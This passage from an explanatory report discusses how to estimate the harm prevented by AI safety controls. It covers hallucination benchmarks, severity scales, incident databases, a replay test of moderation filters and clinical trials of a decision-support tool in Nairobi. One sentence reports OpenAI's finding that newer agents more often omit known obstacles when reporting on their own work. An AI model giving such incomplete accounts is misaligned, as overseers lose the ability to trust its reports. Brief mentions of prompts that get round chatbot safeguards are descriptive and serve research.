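The fourth rate comes from outside the laboratories. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests models, argues that most factual tests encourage guessing because they don't penalise wrong answers. Its own test, AA-Omniscience, has 6,000 difficult questions and penalises wrong answers. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all the questions the model failed to answer correctly, including those where it admitted that it didn't know. In November 2026 the firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting.

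The share of all the model's answers that were wrong is lower than 59%, because it equals the hallucination rate multiplied by the share of questions the model did not get right. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported in November 2025 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had 53% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 88%. It therefore failed to answer 47% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 88% of those, so 41% of all its answers were wrong.

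A more accurate model can have a higher hallucination rate. On the results page of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the most accurate model is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, with 67% right and an overall score of 43. The score is the share right minus the share wrong, so the model got about 24% of the questions wrong, giving a hallucination rate of roughly 73%. The lowest rate on the page, 1%, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that must decline nearly everything it doesn't know. Declining is the right behaviour there, but it doesn't make the small model a better source of answers.

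| Published rate | Model | What it counts | Out of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Wrong claims | All claims, on prompts that resemble real chats |
| 5.8% | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Responses with a major error | All responses to the same prompts |
| 4.2% | GPT-6 Astra | Probably misleading claims about its own capabilities | An unstated number of test items |
| 59% | GPT-6.2 Astra | Wrong guesses | Hard questions that the model did not get right |

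The 5.8% figure would be the best of the four starting points for estimating how often a company's own chatbot gives wrong answers, but only if its customers ask the sort of thing that ChatGPT users ask. None of the four figures is a harm rate. AA-Omniscience counts a wrong guess about an obscure date the same as a wrong guess about a drug dose, and nobody acts on a test answer.

### Grading how bad an error is

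A severity scale is meant to fix the first of these problems. Reviewers define a few levels by their consequences, and several reviewers then rate each error separately. Someone assigns a number to each level, and a control's total is the sum of the numbers for the errors it caught.

Few safety tests measure how severe a failure is. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard tests) and found that 166 of them, 79%, rely mainly or entirely on pass-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The others rely on the developers' own judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason. Pass-fail scoring does make agreement easier, because two reviewers will agree more easily on whether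 a refund date is wrong than on how much the error matters.

Reviewers in medicine can also agree on severity, given enough effort. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated with 2026 models) presents a benchmark built from written questions that Stanford doctors had sent to specialists. The researchers chose 100 cases across ten specialties and altered the details to protect patients. Three physicians then rated each of 4,249 possible actions in these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on a scale from 1 to 9.

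The scale shows both whether the doctor should take an action and how bad a mistake would be. A rating of 7 or more means the doctor should take the action, and leaving it out is an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less means the doctor should not, and recommending it is an error of commission. Errors are mild for actions rated 3 or 7, moderate for 2 or 8, and severe for 1 or 9. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it severe, and otherwise it counted as moderate. For actions that were clearly right or wrong, the three ratings were within two points of each other 95.5% of the time.

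A language model then compared each AI system's advice with the ratings. On 1,410 test labels, its agreement with physicians was 0.80 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The physicians' agreement with one another was 0.78. So the language model graded about as well as another physician would, and it was cheap enough for an analyst to run on every new AI system.

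Severity levels still have to be converted into numbers. NOHARM weighted mild, moderate and severe errors 1, 8 and 24. It chose these weights from a range of candidates because they kept the ranking of models stable. That is a sensible way to rank models, but it does not mean that a severe error does 24 times as much damage as a mild one. Yu and colleagues, in a small benchmark on teenagers' mental health, asked experts for the weights and got 0.1, 0.4 and 1, a ratio of 1 to 4 to 10.

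The choice of severity weights can decide which control looks better. Suppose one checker catches 90 mild errors and 10 moderate ones, and a second catches 20 mild, 5 moderate and 5 severe. With weights of 1, 4 and 10, the first scores 130 and the second 90. With weights of 1, 8 and 24, the first scores 170 and the second 180. An operator could avoid arguing about weights by publishing the count at each severity level, and readers could apply their own weights.

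### Errors that no hallucination checker would catch

The AI systems in NOHARM gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Four commercial tools that search medical references before answering did best. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the system failed to mention something the patient needed. A program that looks for false statements would pass most of these answers, since everything in them may be true. Agents can also leave things out when they report on their own work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its two newest models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles.

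The researchers also scored a policy of doing nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model they tested. Withholding answers can therefore cause harm too. If a checker blocks a consultation because of one wrong dose, the doctor also loses the four correct recommendations that came with it. Unless the doctor has another source, the harm from losing that advice belongs in C, the harm the control causes. A checker that corrected the dose and passed on the rest would be worth much more, even though both would log one catch.

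These percentages are indicators for a set of cases that the researchers selected for clinical significance. The researchers say they are not real-world event rates, so they don't show the share of patients harmed. The grader was strict, often counting an action as omitted when the advice only implied it. The scores also assume that a doctor follows the advice exactly. In a randomised study by the same team, 101 physicians wrote plans with and without AI help. Those with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those with conventional resources, but they left out many of its good recommendations, so doctors evidently filter the advice they get. To value a caught error, a hospital would need to know whether doctors filter out dangerous advice as readily as useful advice, which the study wasn't designed to measure.

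### Weighting by how often people ask

Severity is of little use without frequency, because a control that handles a rare danger perfectly may prevent less harm than a mediocre one that handles a common danger. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction for refusals, which applies equally to any test of a control:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

The result is the share of all requests that are harmful and get through. The example uses refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and prevalence figures from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations.

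| Category | Refused in testing | Harmful requests per million | Get through, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 7,900 | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 59,300 | 11,500 |

These figures differ from a table in the body of the paper, which swaps the refusal rates and the results of the last two categories. Applying the formula to that table's refusal rates gives about 1,500 for violence and 9,000 for sexual content, neither of which matches the table's results. The appendix has the correct rates, and its results follow from the formula.

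The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are only four points apart, but nearly ten times as many sexual requests get through. Sexual content would be the lesser problem only if an average violent response did about ten times as much harm as an average sexual one, which is quite possible, since much of the sexual material will be fiction for adults. The same calculation gives about 6,700 refusals per million for violence and 47,800 for sexual content, and these counts are closer to what we need to measure harm prevented.

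The formula assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the test prompts. This is doubtful because, as with coding agents, invented cases can be easier to catch. Yu and colleagues also warn that WildChat's users are not a representative sample, and say they aim to estimate orders of magnitude. Those estimates are still informative, because they differ by a factor of a thousand between self-harm and sexual content.

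Frequency can also outweigh every other factor. In a mental-health benchmark, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 gave inadequate responses equally often, 12.5% of the time, to teenagers describing suicide attempts that had resulted in injury. The estimated burden of potential harm was 14 times larger for the OpenAI model, because about 20 times as many of these conversations took place on its platform. Per conversation, the estimated burden was somewhat higher for the Anthropic model. A regulator deciding where to require a control would want to compare the total burden, while a parent choosing a chatbot would want to compare the burden per conversation.

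### The pharmacists' method

Hospital pharmacists have been putting a value on caught errors for decades. *Implementation and pharmacoeconomic analysis of a clinical staff pharmacist practice model* (Nesbit et al., 2001) set out a method that many later studies have copied. For each intervention, such as getting a wrong dose changed, a reviewer estimates the chance that the patient would have suffered an adverse drug event without it, choosing 0, 0.01, 0.1, 0.4 or 0.6. The sum of those chances is the expected number of events avoided, and multiplying it by the average cost of an event gives the expected cost avoided.

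As an invented example, suppose pharmacists intercept 100 errors, of which reviewers rate 50 at 0, 30 at 0.01, 15 at 0.1, four at 0.4 and one at 0.6. The expected number of events avoided is 4, so at 5,000 dollars each the pharmacists have saved 20,000 dollars. A strength of this method is that its result is far more modest than "100 errors caught", since half of the interceptions add nothing to the total.

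The total is weak because more than half of it comes from five judgements. If a second reviewer thought the four errors at 0.4 belonged at 0.1, the total would fall to 2.8. The scale has no value between the two, so the reviewers couldn't compromise. Nobody can check their judgements, because the pharmacist caught each error and the patient never took the dose. A reviewer who sees an error in isolation may also forget that a nurse might have queried it, and then the pharmacy and the nurses can both claim the same prevented harm. Reviewers who work for the pharmacy have a reason to overestimate the harm.

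The method would also be harder to apply to a chatbot. Someone reviewing a pharmacist's work knows the patient's age, diagnosis and other drugs, and can usually assume that a nurse would have given the dose, but someone grading a chatbot log sees only a question and a wrong answer, and has to guess whether the user believed it.

Records can sometimes replace the guess. Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright failures might cost a platform that handles about 3.65 million queries a year. They assume that 1% of queries are relevant attempts to get round the model's restrictions and that 0.6% of those succeed. They put the chance that a violation leads to a payment at 0.2%, by dividing the 3,944 copyright suits filed each year in US federal courts by about 2 million takedown notices. The result is 0.44 paid claims a year, with an expected cost of about 14,000 dollars at a typical award of 31,591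 dollars. The 1% is a stand-in, since it covers all attempts to get round the restrictions and not just those about copyright.

Using the typical award is a more serious problem. It is the middle of the distribution on a logarithmic scale, and the range within two standard deviations of it runs from 345 dollars to 2.9 million. Yu and colleagues chose it to describe ordinary conditions, but an expected loss has to include the rare huge awards. If the awards follow a bell curve on that scale, their average is nearly 13 times the typical one, and the expected cost is closer to 180,000 dollars a year. Anyone who values caught hallucinations by the cost of a typical mistake will underestimate the harm prevented in the same way.

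### Putting a value on one today

An operator willing to pay reviewers can count its caught hallucinations reasonably well and sort them by severity with tolerable agreement. But it can only guess how likely a caught error was to do harm, and the best way to improve that guess is probably to study the errors that were not caught. The seat belt formula also applies here. If a checker stops 60% of wrong answers, each harm that still gets through corresponds to 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, harms prevented.

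To use it, the company would have to find wrong answers that reached customers and ask the customers what they did. Suppose it follows up 100 wrong answers and finds that five people lost money. The estimated chance of harm per wrong answer is then 5%, with an interval from about 2% to 11%. Even after grading thousands of answers to find those 100, the company would know the value of its checker only to within a factor of about five. That is precise enough to rule out a control that costs ten times what it could save, but not to choose between two decent ones.

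The calculation also assumes that the errors the checker caught were as dangerous as those it missed. The checker may well be best at spotting absurd statements that customers would have noticed themselves, in which case the true figure is lower. The company could test this by showing people who know the subject an unlabeled mix of caught and missed errors and asking which answers they would have believed.

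## Records of AI incidents and tests of what would have stopped them

The seat belt formula starts from the number of people who died while wearing a belt. The closest equivalent for AI is an incident database, a public list of cases in which an AI system did harm or nearly did. The list leaves out prevented harm, but researchers can test whether a given control would have stopped the harm that did happen.

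### Who records incidents

The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, opened in November 2020. Anyone may submit a report, and editors filter the submissions and give each incident a number. Most cases come from the press, but in mid-November 2026 the five newest reports on the home page came from an AI research group, a Slovenian doctors' chamber, a Japanese city government, a New York medical school and a Taiwanese news agency. The highest incident number was then 1828, which is close to the total number of incidents but may not be the exact count.

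Each incident adds one to the total, whatever its size. In Incident 1824, a Taiwanese romance scam ring allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. In Incident 1825, a self-driving bus hit a stone wall during a trial and injured nobody.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a list roughly ten times as long. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 entries in mid-November 2026. Software gathers the entries from news articles, and an AI system writes the explanation of why each one counts. The monitor also includes hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. Two recent examples are Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese components for data centres and a forecast that Germany may lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years. Neither is a failure that a safety control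 could have stopped, though policymakers may want to know about both.

### What companies must report

The law requires companies to report very little about AI incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as certain hiring software, to report serious incidents to regulators. However, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 delays the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The reporting duty is in a different chapter, but those sections include the rules on which systems count as high-risk, so the duty probably covers few systems until they apply.

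Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The office will also receive reports under its new powers to supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and only if the incident has definitely occurred. New York will allow 72 hours and will also require a report when a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The same events could therefore produce more reports in New York than in California. The New York reports will go to the state's Department of Financial Services. The law takes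 effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

None of these laws will require a report when a chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund date. McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, points out in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the EU and California require reports only of the most serious cases, and that nobody has yet built the means to collect and share such reports at scale. For everyday harms, researchers still depend on incidents that become public.

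### Replaying 68 conversations

In *RealHarm* (2025), Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues at Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, used published incidents to test controls. They reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database and other sources, and kept those in which a chatbot or similar text system had harmed the organisation using it. They also required credible evidence and a published record of all or much of the conversation. Only 68 conversations qualified.

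OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted a corrected version of each conversation, changing only the chatbot's messages, and the researchers edited the draft by hand. They then ran both versions through ten moderation systems, which are products that flag unsafe text. A good system would flag the original and pass the corrected version. For comparison, they gave three general language models the same task and a list of ten kinds of misbehaviour to look for.

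| System | Harmful conversations flagged | Corrected versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 76% | 51% |
| LangChain evaluator | 69% | 12% |
| Lakera | 56% | 49% |
| Granite Guardian | 50% | 25% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 49% | 1% |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 43% | 18% |
| Mistral Moderation | 43% | 28% |
| ShieldGemma | 35% | 18% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 12% | 0% |
| Perspective | 10% | 0% |
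| *GPT-4o* | 90% | 7% |
| *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* | 88% | 4% |
| *Gemini 1.5 Pro* | 75% | 3% |

The last column divides the false alarms by the 68 corrected conversations. Its figures differ from those in Le Jeune and colleagues' "FPR" column, which divides the false alarms by all of a system's flags.

Comparing the harmful conversations with their corrected versions shows whether a tool is reacting to the chatbot's misbehavior. Lakera flagged 56% of the harmful conversations and 49% of the corrected ones, so it raised the alarm almost as often when the chatbot behaved well. Azure flagged fewer harmful conversations but only one of the corrected ones, so its flags depended much more on what the chatbot did wrong.

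The gap between the two columns is probably overstated for some of the ten products. For products that could not process a whole conversation, the researchers checked both the user's and the chatbot's messages in the harmful set, but only the chatbot's in the corrected set. A filter could therefore be credited with a detection for flagging a user's offensive question, while the same question in the corrected set went unchecked and could not trigger a false alarm.

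The general language models had a different advantage. Le Jeune and colleagues derived the ten categories from these incidents, then gave the models those categories as instructions for judging the same incidents. A company would have to write its instructions before it knew what would go wrong.

The sample is also small. Azure's 49% has a 95% interval from about 37% to 60%, and the researchers advise against treating the dataset as a quantitative benchmark. The study dates from April 2025, and newer models have since replaced all three general models it tested. The dataset is public, so anyone can rerun the test on current products. However, the results may overstate how well new models do, because famous failures such as Microsoft's Tay chatbot have probably appeared in their training data.

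False information was the most common problem, making up more than a third of the incidents. General-purpose filters are poorly suited to catching it because they have nothing to check a claim against. In one incident, Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about a discount. A toxicity filter would not flag a polite sentence about fares, but a checker with access to the airline's policy might have caught the mistake.

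### What a replay cannot tell

A replay shows whether a control would have flagged a particular text. To prevent harm, the flag must also trigger an action, such as blocking the reply, before the user acts on the text. A replay also can't show what the user would have done next. Intentional abuse caused 15% of the RealHarm incidents, and one block may not have stopped those users.

It is also unclear how much harm there was to prevent. Le Jeune and colleagues counted harm to the organisation that ran the system, which in 87% of cases was mainly damage to its reputation. Financial loss was the main harm in only two cases. One was an error in a promotional video for Google's Bard chatbot, which contributed to a $100 billion fall in the market value of Google's parent company. A control that stopped a typical RealHarm incident would have spared a company some damage to its reputation, but the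 researchers chose not to measure what it would have done for users.

The organisation made no recorded change to the system after 69% of the incidents, patched it after 19% and shut it down after 12%. Most incidents may have been too minor to need a change, but an organisation can also fix a system without telling anyone, and a public record would then show no change.

The sample leaves out two large groups of events, those that existing safeguards stopped and those that companies kept private. Because it contains only cases that got past existing safeguards, a similar filter may do worse on these 68 conversations than it does in general. The second omission is serious for estimates of harm prevented, because nobody knows what fraction of AI failures the press reports. Suppose a filter stops half of all harmful replies and the press reports ten that got through. By the seat belt formula,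 the filter prevented ten harms if the press reported every case, but about 1,000 if it reported only one in 100.

### Why the totals do not measure safety

The AI Incident Database issued 101 new incident numbers from August to October 2025, according to Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*. It issued about 210 from August to mid-November 2026, raising the monthly rate from about 34 to 60. This increase alone doesn't show that AI became less safe, though Booth (2026), writing in TIME, cited earlier rises in the database's figures as a sign that the technology's potential to cause harm had become clearer.

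The database does not record how much people use AI, however. If people used AI twice as much in late 2026 as a year earlier, incidents per use fell. The OECD monitor reports that incidents have gone down as a share of all AI news. But that share can fall simply because newspapers write more about AI companies' stock, so it is a poor measure of how often people come to harm.

The count also depends on where the editors look. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes 148 incidents added to the database from May to July 2026. Atherton, the database's lead editor, noticed reports of AI-made videos around Kosovo's election, then searched the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents concern Kosovo. Judging by the incident numbers, the database added 109 incidents in the previous three months, so the Kosovo cases account for more than a third of the increase. Some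 of the other additions are old, including a wrongful arrest from 2021. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

Totals for past years change because editors keep adding old cases (Our World in Data, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, 2025). Much of the material comes from journalists, so a harm they find dull may never appear. A company that finds no incidents in the database involving products like its own can't conclude that its product is safe.

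The number of reported incidents can rise even while harm falls. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a study of American states that made companies report data breaches to the state attorney general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because the duty to report deterred careless practices. The number of breaches on file probably rose, which would have made the problem look worse.

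Weighting incidents by severity would help, but that is difficult to do from press reports. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two expert reviewers rated ten incidents from the database. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31 on a version of the kappa scale, far below that of the NOHARM physicians, who had the clinical details. The MIT reviewers had only the reports, some of them incomplete. Ten incidents are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

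### Which incidents a control on the model could reach

The ten products in *RealHarm* all check text going into or out of a language model. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) gives a way to estimate how many incidents such controls could affect. Hoffmann, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), read more than 200 cases from the database and found six ways AI leads to harm. The examples in the table are Hoffmann's, but the last column is a rough judgement of what a filter or refusal training could do.

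| How the harm arises | Example | What a control on the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design: the developer intends it | Apps that make fake nude pictures of real people | Almost nothing, since the developer would have to install it |
| Misuse: only the user intends it | State-backed hackers using ChatGPT for phishing | Refuse some requests, and some harmless ones too |
| Attack on the AI system | Prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards | Detect some attacks |
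| AI failure: errors, malfunctions or bias | An Arkansas program that miscalculated home-care hours for disabled people | Catch errors if it can tell the right answer |
| Failure of human oversight | Reviewers who trusted faulty cheating-detection software | Very little |
| Integration harm: the system works, but does damage where it is used | Starbucks scheduling software that gave staff erratic hours | Very little |

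The incident in the fifth row happened even though a control was in place. A testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had sat an English test on behalf of visa applicants. The software flagged 97% of recordings, so everyone should have realised it was broken. Two members of staff had to agree before a result became invalid, yet reviewers still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the British government cancelled visas as a result. A better model would have helped, and so would having a manager check the totals.

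Hoffmann then classified a random sample of 200 incidents, some of which involved more than one mechanism. AI failure played a part in 89, but that category also covers driver-assistance crashes and wrongful arrests after a false face match, so 89 isn't a count of incidents a filter could have stopped. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell harm by design from misuse, because the reports didn't identify the AI system. A company could have tried to refuse culprits who were misusing its model, but not those who had built their own tool. So for about a quarter of the sample, we can't tell from public reports whether a developer's control could have affected the harm.

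The share of harms that safety measures could prevent is probably lower in the world than in the database. Hoffmann expects integration harms to be underrepresented because journalists prefer more spectacular stories. A filter can do very little about those harms. Some damage, such as the effect on children's education of relying on AI, never takes the form of an incident.

Filters may still work where they apply. But a developer that halved the harmful replies from its model would not halve the number of incidents, so the incident total would be a poor test of whether its filter worked.

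### The case for better records

Incident data are useful even without a total count of incidents. They show kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for, and they supply real cases for replays. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes a way for a company to search for incidents involving AI systems similar to the one it plans to use. A language model writes a short statement of what the AI system in each incident was meant to do, and software compares this with the purpose of the company's system. A firm planning a coding assistant can find a failure in another firm's assistant, even if the underlying models are different.

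Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicines, to see what might work for AI. They find that independent databases often lack industry support and the information people need to learn from a failure. They note that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because people will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Mandatory reports usually cover severe harm, while voluntary ones can cover near misses, which could have done harm but did not.

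Near misses help in estimating harm prevented because they are evidence about h, the chance that an unstopped error does harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and less than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nearly one incident in five does some harm according to the first source, but as few as one in 300 according to the second. The difference probably comes from what staff notice and choose to report. A near-miss reporting system for AI would need a clear definition of a near miss before anyone could use it to estimate h.

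The usual model for voluntary reporting is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it and removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally can't use them to punish anyone. It has received more than two million reports since 1975. A railway version attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join more readily, because they compete hard and already withhold details of their models and training data.

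McGregor adds that a company may stay silent because an injured person's lawyers could obtain any honest account it writes of how its AI system hurt that person. McGregor therefore advises governments to begin with security incidents, for which reporting is well established, and broaden later. This is probably the easiest place to start politically, but it would leave out most of the false information that dominated *RealHarm*. Hoffmann would go further and make reporting mandatory. Wei and Heim warn that vague rules encourage companies to evade them. When NHTSA's requirements were unclear, carmakers denied that faults were safety defects, and one later recalled vehicles for the same faults.

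To estimate harm prevented, any incident report would need to describe the failure and state which controls were running and whether any of them fired. The company would also have to disclose how many conversations or actions its system handled over the same period. Companies with good records have a reason to agree. Without government statistics, McGregor told Bloomberg Government in *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, even the most responsible company will be blamed for harm done by the least responsible one.

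## Controlled experiments on safety controls

An incident record describes a failure that happened while certain controls were running, but not what would have happened without them. An operator can estimate that better by running a controlled experiment, turning a control on for some people, leaving it off for others, and comparing how much harm each group suffers.

Safety controls have to be assigned at random. Suppose the invented chatbot company let customers choose whether to switch on the checker. Careful customers would choose it more often, and they lose less money anyway because they look at their contracts, so the checker would look more effective than it is. If the company instead tosses a coin for each customer, both groups will have about equal numbers of careful people and of every other kind of person, including kinds that nobody thought to record. The company can then use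 the losses of customers without the checker to estimate roughly what the other customers would have lost without it.

The estimate becomes simple:

harm prevented = N × (harm rate without the control − harm rate with it)

A controlled experiment doesn't require separate estimates of r and h, because other safeguards and customers' own good sense operate in both groups. The difference in harm between the groups also includes C, as long as the company records the harm that the control causes and follows up with customers who take their question elsewhere. The drawbacks are that some customers have to go without the control and that the experiment may need a very large number of people.

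### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who train for three years and are not doctors, see most of the patients on their own. As an officer types notes on a visit, a tool called AI Consult sends them to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which checks for likely errors. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that the officer may ignore. A red pop-up shows a warning that the officer must acknowledge before going on, but the officer still makes every decision.

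In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, an officer named Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart, and she heard a whoosh. A specialist confirmed a heart defect that Njeri says she would have missed. This is stronger evidence than most caught errors have, but it doesn't show whether another clinician would have found the defect a month later.

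*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of AI Consult in 15 Penda clinics. In early 2025, Penda switched the tool on for a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic. For the other half, it ran the tool silently and logged the alerts they would have seen. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, graded the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits. Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Based on the published figures, treatment errors occurred in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it.

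The study's headline total is 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the AI group as 20,859 visits where the paper has 20,589, so someone probably swapped two digits, which changes nothing important.

The projection published with the results is a bigger problem because it seems to count every visit to Penda. Korom and colleagues estimated that AI Consult would avert diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year there and treatment errors in 29,000. They divided 400,000 annual visits by the number of visits it took to avert one error, 18.1 for diagnosis and 13.9 for treatment. Penda recorded 87,931 visits in the 79 days of the study, or about 406,000 a year, but 36% of them were of kinds that the study left out, such as people asking for over-the-counter medicine. If the tool averts no errors in those visits,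 the projections fall to about 14,000 and 18,500.

The physicians also graded the officers' notes, which may not match the care the officers gave. By the end, notes were about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other group. Penda told each officer with the tool how often their visits ended with a red alert unresolved, and how they ranked against colleagues. An officer could improve that figure by treating patients better, or by writing notes that GPT-4o was less likely to flag. Grading by two other OpenAI models showed 19% and 22% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, while the physicians' grading showed 13% fewer. Korom and colleagues name Goodhart's law as a possible reason for the difference. The same effect could have slightly influenced the physicians' grades.

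The coaching seems to have mattered a great deal. In the first month, before Penda began coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could easily have been due to chance.

Pairs of physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement (kappa) was between 0.22 and 0.29, far below the 0.78 among the NOHARM physicians. Because the graders did not know which group a visit came from, the disagreement is more likely to hide a real difference than to create one, but it makes the figure of "57% of visits" hard to take literally.

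Penda phones patients eight days after a visit to ask how they are. In the AI group, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda got no answer from about 60% of patients. Feeling better is also an imperfect guide to good treatment. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines, in the physicians' judgment, were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than patients who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they came for.

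Over the course of the study, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, but stayed between 45% and 50% in the silent group. Officers had apparently learned to avoid some errors before the tool could flag them. Judged by its alerts, AI Consult would have seemed to be getting less useful. The silent group was needed to tell learning apart from a run of easier patients.

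One patient in the silent group, a young adult with chest pain, died after AI Consult had logged several red alerts that the officer could not see. Nobody knows whether the officer would have acted on them.

### The 2026 trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured patient outcomes in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's clinics, 52 with AI Consult and 51 without, and analysed 9,347 patients whom those officers saw between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who did not know which group the patients were in phoned them on days 3 and 14, and two doctors independently judged each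 reported event.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours AI Consult and, for an event this rare, means roughly 23% fewer failures. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the result is not statistically significant. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were hospitalised.

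In 2,000 records reviewed by six family physicians, officers with AI Consult were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71). But the interface let officers copy the tool's text into the record, so some of the improvement may come from text GPT-4o wrote. Measures closer to what patients received changed little. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with the tool and 79% without it, and the researchers found no clear difference in how officers handled malaria drugs, high blood pressure or child malnutrition.

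Officers often did not fully follow good advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate. Officers fully followed 19.5%, partly followed 57.3% and ignored the rest. The physicians thought the officer's choice was unjustified in 72% of cases. When a control only gives advice, r depends on the person as much as on the model, so a test of the model alone would overstate r.

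AI Consult cost four cents a patient, and antibiotic spending was about 15 cents a patient lower with it. Agweyu and colleagues are cautious about this saving because the four cents excludes most of the cost of owning and running the system.

### How the raw and adjusted figures can disagree

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, yet the adjusted result favours it. This can happen when the groups contain different mixtures of patients. In an invented example with two clinics, the tool cuts failures by a quarter at both:

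| | Control patients | Control failures | AI patients | AI failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 2,000 | 60 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3,000 | 30 (1%) | 2,000 | 15 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 4,000 | 70 (1.75%) | 4,000 | 75 (1.9%) |

The AI group looks worse overall because more of its patients went to the clinic where failures are common. An adjusted analysis that compares patients within each clinic shows the benefit.

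An uneven mix of clinics probably distorted the raw comparison at Penda too. The Kawangware clinic contributed 24 patients to the control group and 329 to the AI group, while Pipeline contributed 585 and 90. The researchers randomised officers rather than patients, and with only 103 officers, chance can easily put most of a clinic's visits into one group. If failure rates differ between clinics, which is likely, the adjusted figure is the better guide.

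This is still only a model's estimate, and it moves from 0.77 to 0.72 when the model includes patients' age, diagnosis and a few other details. The researchers also report that 14 of the 16 clinics individually favoured AI Consult. These are not 14 independent confirmations, because the model pulls a clinic's estimate towards the overall average when the clinic has few failures, and all 16 had few.

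### No benefit, or too small a trial?

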